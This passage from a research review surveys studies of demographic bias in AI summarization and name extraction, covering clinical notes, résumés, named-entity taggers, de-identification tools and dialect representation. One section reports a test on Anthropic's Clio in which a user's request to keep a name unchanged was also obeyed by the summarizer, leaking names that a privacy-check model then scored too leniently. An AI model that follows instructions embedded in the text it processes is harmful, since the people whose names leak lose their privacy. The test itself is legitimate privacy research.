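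Inclusion is an easy test to pass with news articles, though, because they tend to put the most important facts first, which leaves little to select for a model that stays close to the opening. Steen and Markert warn that bias might be greater where selection is harder, such as when summarizing many documents at once.

They did find differences on their broader measure, representation bias. From the masked summaries, they could tell whether an article had been about men or women about 62% of the time for the most distinguishable version of BART, but only 52% to 55% of the time for Llama 2. Chance would give 50%. They found no accompanying difference in quality.

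### Requests in English and Dutch

Huijzer and Chen asked whether a summary would change a decision. They worked with UWV, the Dutch agency for employment and social security, and used 70 texts in which someone requests something, such as a mortgage, parole or a visa. The texts averaged 120 words, and each gave arguments for and against the request.

The researchers varied the applicant's age (25, 45 or 65), gender and background (European-American, African-American, Mexican, Dutch, Turkish or Moroccan). They either stated gender and background outright or implied them with one of four names. With two languages and seven instructions, this gives 70 × 36 × 5 × 2 × 7 = 176,400 summary prompts. One instruction was the ordinary one, and the other six were meant to reduce bias, for example by telling the model to ignore demographics or to use only sentences from the original. The ordinary instruction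 therefore accounts for 25,200 prompts, which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o each answered twice.

Suppose a man of 65 and a man of 25 make the same loan request. The model summarizes both requests, and a script masks the words that reveal age, gender or background. For each masked summary, the researchers ask the model the yes/no question from the original text and record the probability it gives to "Yes". If the script catches every clue, any gap between the two probabilities must come from what the summaries include and how they are worded. Without masking, a model biased towards younger applicants would favour the 25-year-old whatever the summary contained.

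When the models decided directly from the full requests, both tended to favour women, younger people and African-Americans if the text stated the person's group. The largest gap was in Dutch, where GPT-4o was 19.48 percentage points more likely to approve African-Americans than European-Americans. That figure covers only the 10 of 70 requests on which the model was not almost certain. Across all 70, the gap was 3.70 points.

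With the masked summaries, the only significant difference was that GPT-3.5 in English gave a higher probability of approval to 25-year-olds than to 65-year-olds. Huijzer and Chen write in their results section that this happened when names implied the person's group, but in their conclusion that it happened when the text stated it. They suggest that the difference may be a fluke, which is plausible because they estimated 64 such effects, and about three would look significant by chance alone at the usual 5% threshold. The length and tone of the summaries and their overlap with the source did not differ meaningfully between groups.

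This is fairly strong evidence that the models did not slant summaries of short requests enough to change a decision. It is weaker evidence about care files, because a 120-word text leaves little to omit, and a summary that dropped one of Mrs Adeyemi's two falls might still lead to the same yes-or-no decision.

### Larger tests on résumés

In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) had six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, summarize résumés with names associated with Black or White men and women. Some versions also included clubs, awards or volunteering associated with the group. The researchers compared the summaries on five automatic measures of readability and tone, after checking with human resources staff that differences on these measures matched people's preferences.

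Changing the person's gender made almost no difference in any model. Changing their race made some difference in every model except Cohere's Command-R. It made the most difference in Mixtral 8x7B, where 16.76% of the statistical tests were significant. Each test covered many summaries, so this does not mean that one summary in six was biased. Smaller models seemed to do somewhat worse.

Seshadri and colleagues did not report how much the summaries changed when they replaced a name with another from the same group. They did make such replacements in a separate task, ranking résumés against a job advertisement, and found that harmless changes could affect the rankings as much as demographic ones. Some of the racial differences in the summaries may therefore come from a general sensitivity to changes in the text rather than from race.

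The largest experiment addresses part of this problem. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) generated 982,656 summaries with GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-9B. They built 1,073 artificial résumés from official US job descriptions, matched them with real vacancies and gave each résumé eight names, for men and women from four racial or ethnic groups. Each summary had three factual sentences and a fourth that assessed how well the applicant suited the job. The models had to refer to the applicant as "they" throughout.

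On average, changing the name made little difference to the summaries. The largest difference in length between groups was 0.71 tokens, in summaries of roughly 85 to 120 tokens, and average tone differed by no more than about 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. The factual sentences were well supported by the résumés regardless of the name.

The differences were in the fourth sentence, mostly in a few extreme cases. When one applicant for a chief executive's job had an Asian woman's name, Llama's summary listed "the ability to direct staff". When the same applicant had a Black man's name, it listed "staff management, organizational development, and fiscal accountability". The first phrase describes what the applicant could do, while the second sounds like work the applicant has done.

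Nghiem and colleagues also ran each version twice under the same name to measure how much the wording varied without a name change. In GPT-4o-mini's summaries, changing the name produced large shifts about as often as rerunning the model did, and in the other three models' summaries it produced them more often. But when a name change caused a large shift, a rerun under the same name also caused one in 72% to 88% of cases, so most of the affected résumés were ones the model described inconsistently whatever the name.

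They argue that the demographic contrast between names causes the extra variation, partly because changing the name across racial groups produced large shifts more often than changing it within one. The design doesn't fully support this, because men and women of the same race shared a surname. A change within a racial group therefore altered only the first name, while a change across groups altered both names, and the larger change to the text might alone explain the result.

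Two models then scored the applicants. When they read the full résumés, some groups consistently scored higher than others. When GPT-4o-mini read only the fourth sentence of the four-sentence summary, its scores showed no significant difference between groups, but they varied more for the same résumé under different names. Scores for the eight versions differed by at least two points out of ten for 14.0% of résumés, compared with 5.4% when it read the full résumé and 5.9% when it read the whole summary.

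This instability is not demographic skew, because no group consistently gained or lost. It still matters to the applicant, who would have scored differently under another name and has no way of knowing. No human recruiter took part, so the effect on actual hiring is unknown.

### Clinical summaries

Many medical studies test models by changing the patient's group, but most measure decisions rather than summaries. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* reviews several of them, including audits of five commercial models in which changing the patient's gender altered the triage result in 9.9% to 43.8% of cases. These figures can't be assumed to apply to summaries, since Huijzer and Chen found that the same models can be biased in one task and not the other.

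The closest clinical tests concern text written for or about patients. The same review describes one in which researchers gave ChatGPT the records of 100 encounters with HIV patients four times, changing only race or ethnicity, and compared the tone, subjectivity and reading ease of the output. A similar test of discharge instructions from four language models found no difference between any two racial or ethnic groups that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. That null result deserves the same weight as a positive one, but it covers only style and readability, and instructions that left out a warning for one group could be just as easy to read.

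Rickman's method is now easier to apply in hospitals. *A Pipeline for Generating Longitudinal Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Large Language Models* (2026) describes software that produces artificial patient records, which avoid the privacy rules that restrict work on real ones. The software includes a bias test modelled on Rickman's, in which language models change the patient's gender in the notes and other models check the discharge summaries for differences. Using models as judges is the test's weak point, because the judges that Fox, Markham and colleagues tested often missed omissions, and omission was the main problem in Gemma's summaries.

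### Why the results differ

Gemma and Llama 3 summarized the same notes under the same length limits, and only Gemma showed a significant difference, so the choice of model matters. A buyer therefore can't infer much about one product from a test of another, even one of similar size and age. Rickman cites other research in which Llama 3 showed more gender bias on text drawn from Wikipedia, so a good result may not carry over to other documents.

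The researchers' choice of measure matters nearly as much. Steen and Markert's inclusion score counts people, so it could not have detected the missing diagnoses that Rickman found. Huijzer and Chen would have missed them too, unless the lost details had changed a decision.

Differences can also cancel out in an average. In Rickman's experiment, BART used mental health terms 1,608 times for women and 1,704 times for men, which is not a significant difference. But it used "emotional" 33 times for women and six times for men, and "anxious" once for women and 30 times for men.

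Counting individual words has the opposite weakness. With thousands of words to test, some will differ by chance, and the corrections that guard against this can also discard real differences. BART used "unwise" 12 times for women and five times for men, but the difference is not statistically significant. In one pair of summaries, it added a sentence saying that the woman "continues to make unwise decisions about her care needs" but did not do so for the man. Rickman argues that even one such sentence could affect how a social worker treats someone, and this seems right. However, the example does not show that BART generally tends to call women unwise.

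The effect of document length is harder to assess. Huijzer and Chen's requests averaged 120 words and Rickman's notes had at most 500, whereas a real care file can cover decades. Rickman sees no compelling reason to expect different results with longer documents, while Steen and Markert think models might show more bias when it is harder to choose what to include. Steen and Markert seem more likely to be right about omissions, because a model that has to reduce 20 years of notes to one page must leave out nearly everything. But the most serious facts could also recur so often in a long file that a model rarely misses them.

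All five experiments used models from 2024 or earlier. Newer models may well leave out less, but what they do leave out could still differ across groups.

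## Extraction tests that change only a name or a group label

Name recognition is the easiest of these tasks to test because a system either finds a name or misses it, while a summary can leave out a lot and still be good. Since 2019, researchers have put thousands of names into fixed sentences and counted how many each system recognized as people. The early systems often missed more names associated with women, or with Black, Hispanic or Asian people. Recent language models find nearly all common American names but do worse on unusual ones.

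### One sentence, many names

The researcher writes a template, a sentence with a gap for the name, such as "I spoke to ___ about the visit". Every name goes into the same gap, so the rest of the sentence cannot by itself explain why the system finds one name and misses another.

Suppose a researcher tries eight names in that sentence. The results here are invented.

| Name | People with that name | Label the system gives | Result |
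|---|---|---|---|
| Florence | 600 | Place | Missed |
| Hannah | 300 | Person | Found |
| Hope | 50 | None | Missed |
| Ruth | 50 | Person | Found |
| Daniel | 500 | Person | Found |
| Peter | 300 | Person | Found |
| Frank | 150 | Person | Found |
| Mark | 50 | None | Missed |

The system finds two of the four women's names and three of the four men's, so recall is 0.50 for women and 0.75 for men when every name counts equally. When each name is weighted by the number of people who have it, recall is 0.35 for women (350 of 1,000) and 0.95 for men (950 of 1,000). The gap grows from 0.25 to 0.60 because one of the missed names is the most common women's name on the list.

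The two mistakes on women's names would also have different consequences if the council used the system to redact the names of both people and places. The system would remove "Florence", despite labelling it as a place, but leave "Hope" visible.

Names differ in length and frequency as well as in the group they suggest, and some are also ordinary words. A careful test therefore compares names of similar frequency, but few early tests did.

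### Tests from 2019 to 2023

Mehrabi, Gowda and colleagues (2019), in *Man is to Person as Woman is to Location*, ran five widely used taggers (Flair, CoreNLP 3.9 and three sizes of spaCy 2.1) on US baby names from 1880 to 2018. With the template "[name] is a person" and each name weighted by its popularity, all five had higher error rates for girls' names. The paper plots the gap by year without stating its largest value, but it lists Flair's mistakes for 2018. The five most popular girls' names that Flair got wrong that year belonged to 39,471 babies, compared with 20,930 for the five most popular boys' names it got wrong. Charlotte, which Flair labelled as a place, accounted for 12,940 of the girls.

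Version 2.1 of spaCy's medium model made more errors than version 2.0, and on average the increase was twice as large for girls' names as for boys'.

*Assessing Demographic Bias in Named Entity Recognition* (Mishra, He and Belli, 2020) added race and religion. It used 123 first names associated with Black, White, Hispanic or Muslim men and women, in sentences such as "Alya told Jasmine that Andrew could pay with cash". SpaCy's small model had the largest gap, recognizing White men's names 77% of the time and Black women's names 30%. A tagger based on ELMo, a language model that processes words letter by letter, had the most even results, with recognition rates ranging from 81% for Muslim women's names to 93% for Muslim men's.

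In *Behind the Mask*, Mansfield, Paullada and Howell (2022) tested three redaction tools that companies use: Amazon Comprehend, Google's Data Loss Prevention and Microsoft's open-source Presidio. They filled 32 templates from real customer-service chats with names from US mortgage applications, New York birth records and the list of members of Congress. Among mortgage applicants' first names of similar frequency, Google's tool missed 51.2% of those associated with Asian and Pacific Islander people and 18.6% of those associated with White people. The gap was larger among the New York names, which were not matched for frequency. Google's tool missed 62.8% of Black girls' names and 25.2% of White boys' names.

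The gaps were not all in the same direction. In another frequency-matched comparison, Amazon's tool missed slightly fewer Black-associated names (20.0%) than White-associated ones (21.3%), though only 20 of the names were Black-associated. Miss rates were also much lower for full names. When tested on the full names of members of Congress, Google's tool missed 12.1% of Asian and Pacific Islander names and 6.7% of names in the group that combined White and other members. Tests on first names alone may therefore exaggerate the gap for a hospital letter that gives full names, but not for a case note that refers to someone only as "Hope".

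*In the Name of Fairness* (Xiao, Lim and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to the de-identification of clinical notes. It tested only patients' names, and most of the systems performed significantly differently by gender, race or both.

### Names one letter away from something else

Most of those systems were taggers trained to label words. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (Pham, Kairouz and colleagues, 2026) tests whether modern language models make the same sort of mistake. Its benchmark, AmBench, contains about 12,000 real names, each one letter away from the name of a place, firm, mineral, syndrome or bacterium. For example, the surname Adomite resembles "adamite", a mineral. The researchers used Wikidata, a public database, to remove any name that exactly matched something other than a person.

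Pham and colleagues then had GPT-4o write two-sentence texts that would suit either a person or a thing, and two people checked the results. One text begins "I recently read about", followed by the name, and then says that "the subject" can be deceptive at first glance. Each name went into five texts, which made about 60,000 tests. The researchers asked twelve language models to list the personal information in each text and counted how often the models listed the name as a person's. For comparison, they used 200 of the most common US first names of the past century. The table gives recall for six of the models.

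| Model | Place | Firm | Syndrome | Mineral | Bacterium | All ambiguous names | Common US names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.996 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.993 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.98 | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.996 |
| GPT-5 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.974 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.962 |
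| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.865 |

The figure for all ambiguous names gives more weight to the types with more names. Syndromes and firms make up nearly three-quarters of the list, and minerals about 5%. If all five types counted equally, GPT-5-mini's recall would be 0.82 instead of 0.86.

A larger model was not necessarily safer. GPT-5 missed twice as many ambiguous names as GPT-5-mini and found only 12% of the mineral-like ones. Llama 3.1 8B looks the fairest because it did equally well on both lists, but about 4.5% of the names it reported in the ambiguous texts were false, compared with 0.04% for GPT-5-mini.

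Models also failed in different ways. DeepSeek R1 labelled 54% of the firm-like names as organizations and overlooked almost none, so a redaction tool that removes organizations would still have removed the mislabelled names. GPT-4o left 84% of the mineral-like names out of its answers, so a redaction tool relying on those answers would have left them in the document.

Some of these may not be mistakes. Nothing in the text about Adomite shows that Adomite is a person, and a reader who didn't know the surname might well take it for a mineral. Pham and colleagues showed some of the texts to 204 volunteers, who recognized 66% of the ambiguous names and 97% of the common ones as people. They recognized 33% of the mineral-like names. These percentages are not directly comparable with the models' overall recall, because the survey concentrated on names that models often got wrong. The volunteers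 also labelled 40% of real places, firms and other things as people.

Pham and colleagues reply that a privacy tool shouldn't be measured against untrained volunteers, and that a person would at least notice that a name is there. This is a good argument about redaction tools, since a tool that is unsure about "Adomite" can remove it. The volunteers' results are a more reasonable standard for a system that builds a database of people.

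Two hints in the instructions helped. The first was to consider whether an unusual word might be a name, and the second added a worked example very similar to the test texts.

| Model | No hint | General hint | Hint with example |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.87 |

Most of the gain came from the example, but a developer could write one only after learning what kind of name the model misses. The general hint is a more realistic remedy, but it helped little.

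Newer models do about as well without any hint. In an addendum, Pham and colleagues report recall of 0.92 to 0.93 for Gemini 3.0 Pro and Flash, with no false names and nearly perfect recall on the common list. The models still failed about one test in 13.

The study shows that protection can depend on how a name is spelled, but it does not report recall by gender or ethnicity. Its list mixes first names and surnames that have little in common except a resemblance to some other word, so the people who have them are not a demographic group. Whether the spelling effect produces demographic skew depends on who has such names, which would need separate measurement.

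### The test on Clio

Pham and colleagues also tested parts of Clio, which Anthropic uses to study how people use Claude without staff reading the conversations. In Clio's first step, a Claude model summarizes each conversation and is instructed to leave out names and all other proper nouns. The researchers wrote simulated conversations in which a user asks for help paraphrasing an AmBench text, then ran this step on them with Claude 3.5 Haiku.

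At first, common US names leaked into more of the summaries (7.60%) than the ambiguous names did (3.92% on average). Most of the common names that leaked, such as Austin and Virginia, are also place names.

The order reversed when the user's message contained a request to keep the name unchanged. The request was meant for the chatbot, but the summarizer sometimes followed it too. Ambiguous names now leaked into 18.20% of summaries, while the rate for common names stayed at 7.58%. The leak rate depended heavily on the type of name, at 35.42% for mineral-like names and 0.81% for firm-like names.

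Clio also has a privacy check, in which a Claude model scores text from 1 (identifies someone) to 5 (identifies no one). Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave an average of 1.36 to summaries that had leaked a common name and 2.28 to those that had leaked an ambiguous one, so the check was weaker for the names that now leaked most. The average for mineral-like names was 3.35, which is high enough to pass the check because Clio removes only text that scores below 3.

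After this stage, Clio groups similar summaries, discards small groups and writes a new description of each remaining group. The experiment did not include those steps, so a leak here does not mean that anyone at Anthropic would see the name.

### Names from several traditions

In *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification*, Zambare, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) came closer to comparing groups of people. They took English discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, a US hospital database in which blanks replace the real identifiers. They filled the blanks using Faker, a program that invents names, addresses, phone numbers and other details in the style of a chosen country or language.

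The researchers fine-tuned every model except Llama 3.3 70B (that is, trained them further for one task) on 1,000 notes with American identifiers. Llama received only written instructions. The researchers then tested the models on 500 notes with identifiers from each of five other traditions. The table shows recall for all identifiers, not just names.

| Model | American | Mandarin | Spanish | Hindi | French | Bengali |
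|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| ClinicalBERT | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

BERT, a small language model that Google released in 2018, missed 1% of American identifiers and 25% of Bengali ones. A hospital that tested it only on American-style records would not have found this gap. The models tested did much better on British, Australian and Canadian identifiers, of which BERT missed 1% to 3%.

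Llama 3.3 70B protected groups most evenly, but it removed too much. Its precision on the Hindi version was 0.62, so nearly four in ten of the words it blacked out were not identifiers. It was also slow, processing about ten words a second on two processors, while BERT processed about 2,000 on one. A hospital with millions of notes might reasonably choose the faster model without knowing that its protection is unequal.

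Results for names alone show that the gap has more than one source. BERT found nearly all the British names, about 59% of the Hindi ones and about 53% of the Bengali ones. With Mandarin identifiers, it found about 91% of names but only 80% of identifiers overall, so addresses or other details must have accounted for many of the misses.

Zambare and colleagues also compared men's and women's names and concluded that there was no disparity. This is broadly true of the averages, where most differences were below 0.05, but it overlooks a pattern in the French names. All nine of their fine-tuned models missed more of the women's names than the men's, by two to six percentage points. BERT, for example, missed 10% of the women's names and 4% of the men's. Mandarin names showed no such pattern, and several models did slightly better on the women's. Faker draws names from fixed lists, some of them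 short, so a few awkward names could account for a difference this large.

Zambare and colleagues found a simple remedy, which was to fine-tune BERT on notes with identifiers from all the traditions. This raised its recall on Bengali identifiers from 0.75 to 0.998. Recall still reached 0.995 when they left Bengali out of the training. They repeated this test with three models and eight traditions, and the lowest recall on a tradition left out of training was 0.951.

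This suggests that a model doesn't need examples from every group, only enough variety to stop it from relying on American patterns. Faker generated both the training and the test identifiers, though, so part of the gain may come from the models learning Faker's patterns. Real notes contain nicknames, misspellings and half-remembered addresses that Faker does not generate.

### Twenty-five languages

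Those notes were all in English. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to generate 13,427 documents in 25 languages, containing 51 types of personal information, from names to religion and trade-union membership. It ran five detectors on 1,000 of the documents, 40 in each language.

| Detector | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.636 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.597 |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 0.512 |
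| GLiNER | 0.320 |
| Presidio | 0.195 |

The two general-purpose language models led in every language, and Presidio, which relies heavily on fixed patterns, always came last. A buyer choosing a detector for several languages can use that ranking, but it doesn't show whether speakers of one language get worse protection than speakers of another. REDACT is not a swap test, because its documents differ from one language to the next. A low score may mean only that a language's documents were harder, and 40 is a small sample. The software can hold the content fixed and vary one feature at a time, but Vats and colleagues have left that experiment for later.

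All five detectors were weak at identifying the parts of a name, such as the given name and the family name. The documents failed only one of six quality checks, the one on dividing names into parts, where the problems arose with patronymics (names taken from the father's), compound surnames and unusual name orders. Some apparent mistakes on such names may therefore be errors in the answer key. Mistakes about name parts also matter less for redaction than for filling in a form, because a redaction tool can remove a whole name without knowing which part is which.

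### Adding a group label

A person's group could also affect whether a system extracts other facts about them. In *Large Language Models to Identify Social Determinants of Health in Electronic Health Records*, Guevara, Chen and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned versions of Google's Flan-T5 to find mentions of patients' employment, housing, transport, parental status, relationships and social support. They then added words for race or ethnicity and gender to the text and checked whether the answer changed. The fine-tuned models changed their answers significantly less often than ChatGPT did.

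In Mrs Adeyemi's notes, the equivalent would be to add "Black woman" to the sentence about her daughter doing the shopping and see whether the model still records that she has family support. Her support is the same either way, so if the answer changes, one of the two answers must be wrong.

Changed answers show skew only if they harm one group more than another and occur more often than changes caused by an irrelevant word such as "tall". The rerun of the pain-treatment test showed why the second condition is needed.

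### Why systems miss some names

An obvious explanation is that some names are scarce in the training data. Mehrabi and colleagues found that girls' names made up 62% of the distinct names in US records but 42% of those in the training portions of two datasets used to build many taggers. Mishra and colleagues searched one of these datasets, CoNLL-2003, a collection of Reuters news from 1996, for the names in their own study. They found the White men's names 148 times and none of the Black women's names.

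But these counts predict accuracy poorly. The White women's names appeared only 17 times in the same dataset and the Hispanic men's names 89 times, yet one tagger trained on it recognized 97% of the White women's names and 79% of the Hispanic men's. That tagger also used GloVe, a set of numerical word profiles learned from web pages. The names appeared on those pages too, where the surrounding words may have suggested something other than a person. In newer models, how a tokenizer splits a name may also affect accuracy.

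Mishra and colleagues also tried an invented name, Syedtiastephen. The ELMo tagger recognized it 93% of the time, slightly more often than the average for any group of real names. Two of the three real names the tagger missed most were Jana and Santiago, which it tended to label as places. An unfamiliar name was easier for that tagger than one it associated with something else. Other taggers relied on familiarity, and spaCy's large model recognized the invented name only 30% of the time.

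There is stronger evidence that tools miss names because they resemble other words. In the test of commercial tools, Mansfield and colleagues found that the average miss rate was 42% for first names with another meaning in English and 24% for the rest. Many of the most frequently missed Asian and Pacific Islander names were two-letter words such as "In", "Do" and "So". But the tools missed Egypt, a Black-associated name, more often than Georgia, a White-associated one, although both are also places. At nearly every name length, names associated with Asian and Pacific Islander people also had higher miss rates than White-associated and Hispanic-associated names, so shortness explains only part of the difference.

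AmBench supports the same cause less firmly than it seems to, because its ambiguous names are rare as well as similar to other words, while its comparison list contains only very common names. Adding a list of rare names that don't resemble other words would separate the effect of rarity from the effect of resemblance. For firm-like and bacterium-like names, recall generally rose with the number of Google results for the name, which suggests that rarity contributes. For mineral-like names, most models improved with popularity up to a point and then got worse.

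The surrounding sentence can matter more than the name. The average miss rate ranged from 6% to 100% across Mansfield and colleagues' 32 templates. In AmBench, Gemini 2.5 Flash recognized some names in one text but missed them in another with the same structure. This happened with at least 10% of the names of every ambiguous type.

Untidy writing has a similar effect. In *Mind the Gap*, Zafar and Nowaczyk (2026) found that spaCy's recall for place names fell from 0.73 in clean text to 0.46 in messy text, while its recall for people's names barely changed, from 0.97 to 0.95. They attribute the place-name errors to invented towns, such as Kellieborough, that were not in the model's training data. But the clean text also contained invented towns, so the messiness must account for much of the fall. They did not compare demographic groups.

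In the experiment by Mishra and colleagues, removing capital letters reduced name recognition far more. CoreNLP recognized 97% of White women's names with normal capitals but 6% in lower case. The gap between groups almost vanished, but only because CoreNLP missed nearly everyone.

These causes need different remedies. Training on more varied names, as Zambare and colleagues did, should help with a surname like Adeyemi if it is rare in the model's training data. It would probably help little with the daughter's name, Hope, because the word is already common in that data and the model has to use the context "her daughter, Hope" to identify it as a name.

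## Comparisons on text people really produced: dialect, regional English and patient groups

A swap test can turn Mrs Adeyemi into Mr Adeyemi because only a few words in her notes reveal her sex. Dialect affects grammar, spelling and vocabulary throughout a text, so changing it means rewriting the whole document, and the result may not resemble what speakers of the dialect write. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) notes that most tests of that dialect use text converted from standard English by rules or language models, which understates the effects of the real dialect. Life experience is even harder to swap, because changing "Black" to "white" in a man's account of growing up in a segregated neighbourhood produces an account that matches no real person's life.

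Researchers therefore also compare how systems handle texts that people from different groups really wrote or spoke. But the texts differ in content too, so a gap in the output may come from the source rather than the system. For example, if members of one group talk more about church, church should appear more often in summaries of their texts.

### Life stories told by Black and white Americans

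Subbiah, Mian and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Story Gets Told?*, analysed 154 interviews in which American adults described their lives as if they were chapters of a book. Interviewees averaged about 3,000 words each. In the full set of interviews, 64% of participants were women, 57% were white and 43% were Black.

A privacy agreement ruled out commercial models, so the researchers ran three small open-weight models from 2024 on their own computers: Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Each model summarized every interview five times. Each summary described in five to seven sentences how the person found meaning in life, then listed their core values. The researchers repeated this with an added sentence stating the interviewee's real race and gender, such as "The interviewee is a Black man".

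Without the added sentence, word overlap between the summaries and the interviews was about the same for every group. Similarity in meaning, which the researchers scored with a language model, varied more. With Llama-3.2-3B, white men's summaries were closer to their interviews than those of Black men and Black women. With Llama-3.1-8B, white men's were closer than white women's, and with Qwen, Black men's were further from their interviews than everyone else's. These scores are a rough measure, but better performance on standard American English would explain only a gap between races, not one between white men and white women. Subbiah and colleagues point to research showing that white men are over-represented in training data.

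Some differences clearly came from the interviews. The models listed faith as a core value more often for Black participants, 71% of whom described themselves as very spiritual, compared with 26% of white participants.

Adding the sentence about race and gender avoids this problem because the interview stays the same. With the added sentence, Llama-3.1-8B listed hard work more often for white men and less often for white women. Llama-3.2-3B listed perseverance less often for Black women. All three models listed self-awareness, growth or personal growth less often for Black men. The researchers report shifts in 20 themes for four groups and three models, or 240 comparisons. About 12 of those would look significant by chance at the 5% level. The result for Black men is harder to dismiss as chance because it recurred in every model, though not always for the same theme.

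Three psychology researchers (one doctoral student and two undergraduates) also read eight of the interviews in full and rated the summaries. The table shows how often they found stereotypes.

| Model | Gender stereotypes, women | Gender stereotypes, men | Racial stereotypes, Black interviewees | Racial stereotypes, white interviewees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% | 33% | 21% | 0% |
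| Llama-3.2-3B | 8% | 25% | 8% | 0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 12% | 33% | 21% | 0% |

The raters also judged summaries of men's interviews less faithful than summaries of women's for all three models. On a four-point scale, Llama-3.1-8B scored 2.71 for men and 3.54 for women. It also scored lower for Black interviewees than for white interviewees (2.92 against 3.33), but Qwen scored the same for both groups and Llama-3.2-3B scored higher for Black interviewees.

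Subbiah and colleagues conclude that their automatic measures are consistent with what the experts observed, but the match is loose. On the automatic measures, summaries made white men sound more competent than other groups, relative to their interviews, whereas the experts thought that men came across as less competent than women. There were only four men and four women, so one unusual life story could account for much of any difference, and the raters gave exactly the same score only 58% of the time.

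The raters' written comments are more worrying than their scores. Summaries of one interview consistently left out a brother's death. Another woman spoke at length about being sexually abused as a child, and her summary did not mention it. The researchers suggest that safety training may have taught the model to avoid the subject. They also asked raters about completeness and serious omissions, but discarded the answers because the raters mistakenly thought the summaries covered the whole interview rather than just the chapter question. The study therefore can't show whether such omissions were more common for one group.

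Models also changed the meaning of what people said. One Black interviewee described growing up in Black communities with few positive experiences of white people, and a model summarized this as "hatred for white people".

Social scientists often publish a positionality statement explaining how their background may affect their reading of other people's lives. Subbiah and colleagues propose an equivalent for language models, a chart of the traits and themes that a model emphasizes or plays down for each group. They argue that summarizing a life requires choices about what matters, and that a model makes those choices consistently, as if from a standpoint. They do not claim that a model has an identity or experiences.

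There is good evidence for a general standpoint. The models most often listed resilience, family and personal growth, and they tended to tell the stories more positively than the interviewees had. The instruction to describe how someone finds meaning in life probably encouraged this, so a different instruction might produce a different standpoint. There is weaker evidence that the standpoint varies with race and gender. Subbiah and colleagues caution that many of the significant differences are small and that some of the models may still be good enough to use.

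### Whose posts get into a summary

A summary of many people's comments can leave some of them out. Suppose a council asks residents about a bus route and receives 100 replies, 60 in standard English and 40 in a local dialect. A tool selects ten replies as a summary, and only one is in the dialect. A proportional selection would have included four.

A random draw would include one dialect reply or none about 4% of the time, so this summary alone is weak evidence of skew. The same result across many topics would be much stronger evidence. How much a skew matters depends on what people wrote. If everyone complained about late buses, the summary loses little. But if 12 of the dialect writers, and nobody else, said that the first bus no longer gets them to work on time, there is a 70% chance that the one dialect reply in the summary won't mention it.

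In *Dialect Diversity in Text Summarization on Twitter*, Keswani and Celis (2020) found this kind of imbalance in seven older algorithms that summarize by selecting posts. They used tweets from 2013 that a statistical model had labelled as African American English or white English with a probability of at least 99%. In most tests, the summaries contained a smaller share of African American English than the full collection did. For example, 10% of tweets containing "funny" were in African American English, compared with 2% to 6% of the tweets in 50-tweet summaries. For tweets containing "morning", however, two of the algorithms raised the share from 20% to at least 40%.

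The African American English tweets were shorter, at about eight words compared with 11, which may have disadvantaged them with algorithms that score posts by their words. Keswani and Celis also note that the white English tweets had a much larger vocabulary, but there were ten times as many of them, which would make the vocabulary larger anyway.

Their remedy was to give an algorithm 28 example tweets, half in each dialect, and favour posts that resembled them. This usually helped, but its effect was hard to control. For "funny", it raised the share of African American English in one algorithm's output from 4% to 22%, more than twice the share in the collection, and lowered it in another's from 6% to 4%.

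*Analyzing the Dialect Diversity in Multi-document Summaries* (Olabisi, Hudson and colleagues, 2022) compared algorithms' summaries with human ones. Ten volunteers, who did not know the study was about dialect, summarized tweets on 25 topics. Each topic had 90 tweets, 30 each in African American, Hispanic and white English, and the volunteers picked the five that best captured the main points. On average, each dialect made up between 29.5% and 37.4% of the tweets they picked, a gap of about eight percentage points between the most and least represented dialects. The gap was 15 points for the TextRank algorithm and 17 for one based on Longformer, but only four for one based on BERT.

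These gaps must be calculated from averages across topics, because five tweets can't be divided equally among three groups. The most even split is two, two and one, which leaves a gap of 20 points. Averages can hide imbalances in individual summaries, and TextRank's summaries varied much more from topic to topic than the volunteers' did.

Language models usually write summaries in their own words, so there are no selected tweets to count. Olabisi and Agrawal (2024), in *Understanding Position Bias Effects on Fairness in Social Multi-Document Summarization*, instead scored how similar each summary was to each group's tweets. They gave seven models the same 25 topics, with the tweets either shuffled or grouped by dialect. The table shows the difference between the highest and lowest group scores, where 0 means the summary is equally similar to all three groups' tweets.

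| Model | White English first | African American English first | Hispanic English first | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Average of all seven | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.04 |

BART's summaries strongly favoured whichever group's texts came first, and shuffling the texts nearly removed the gap. A council that sorts replies by neighbourhood before summarizing them could therefore skew the summary by accident.

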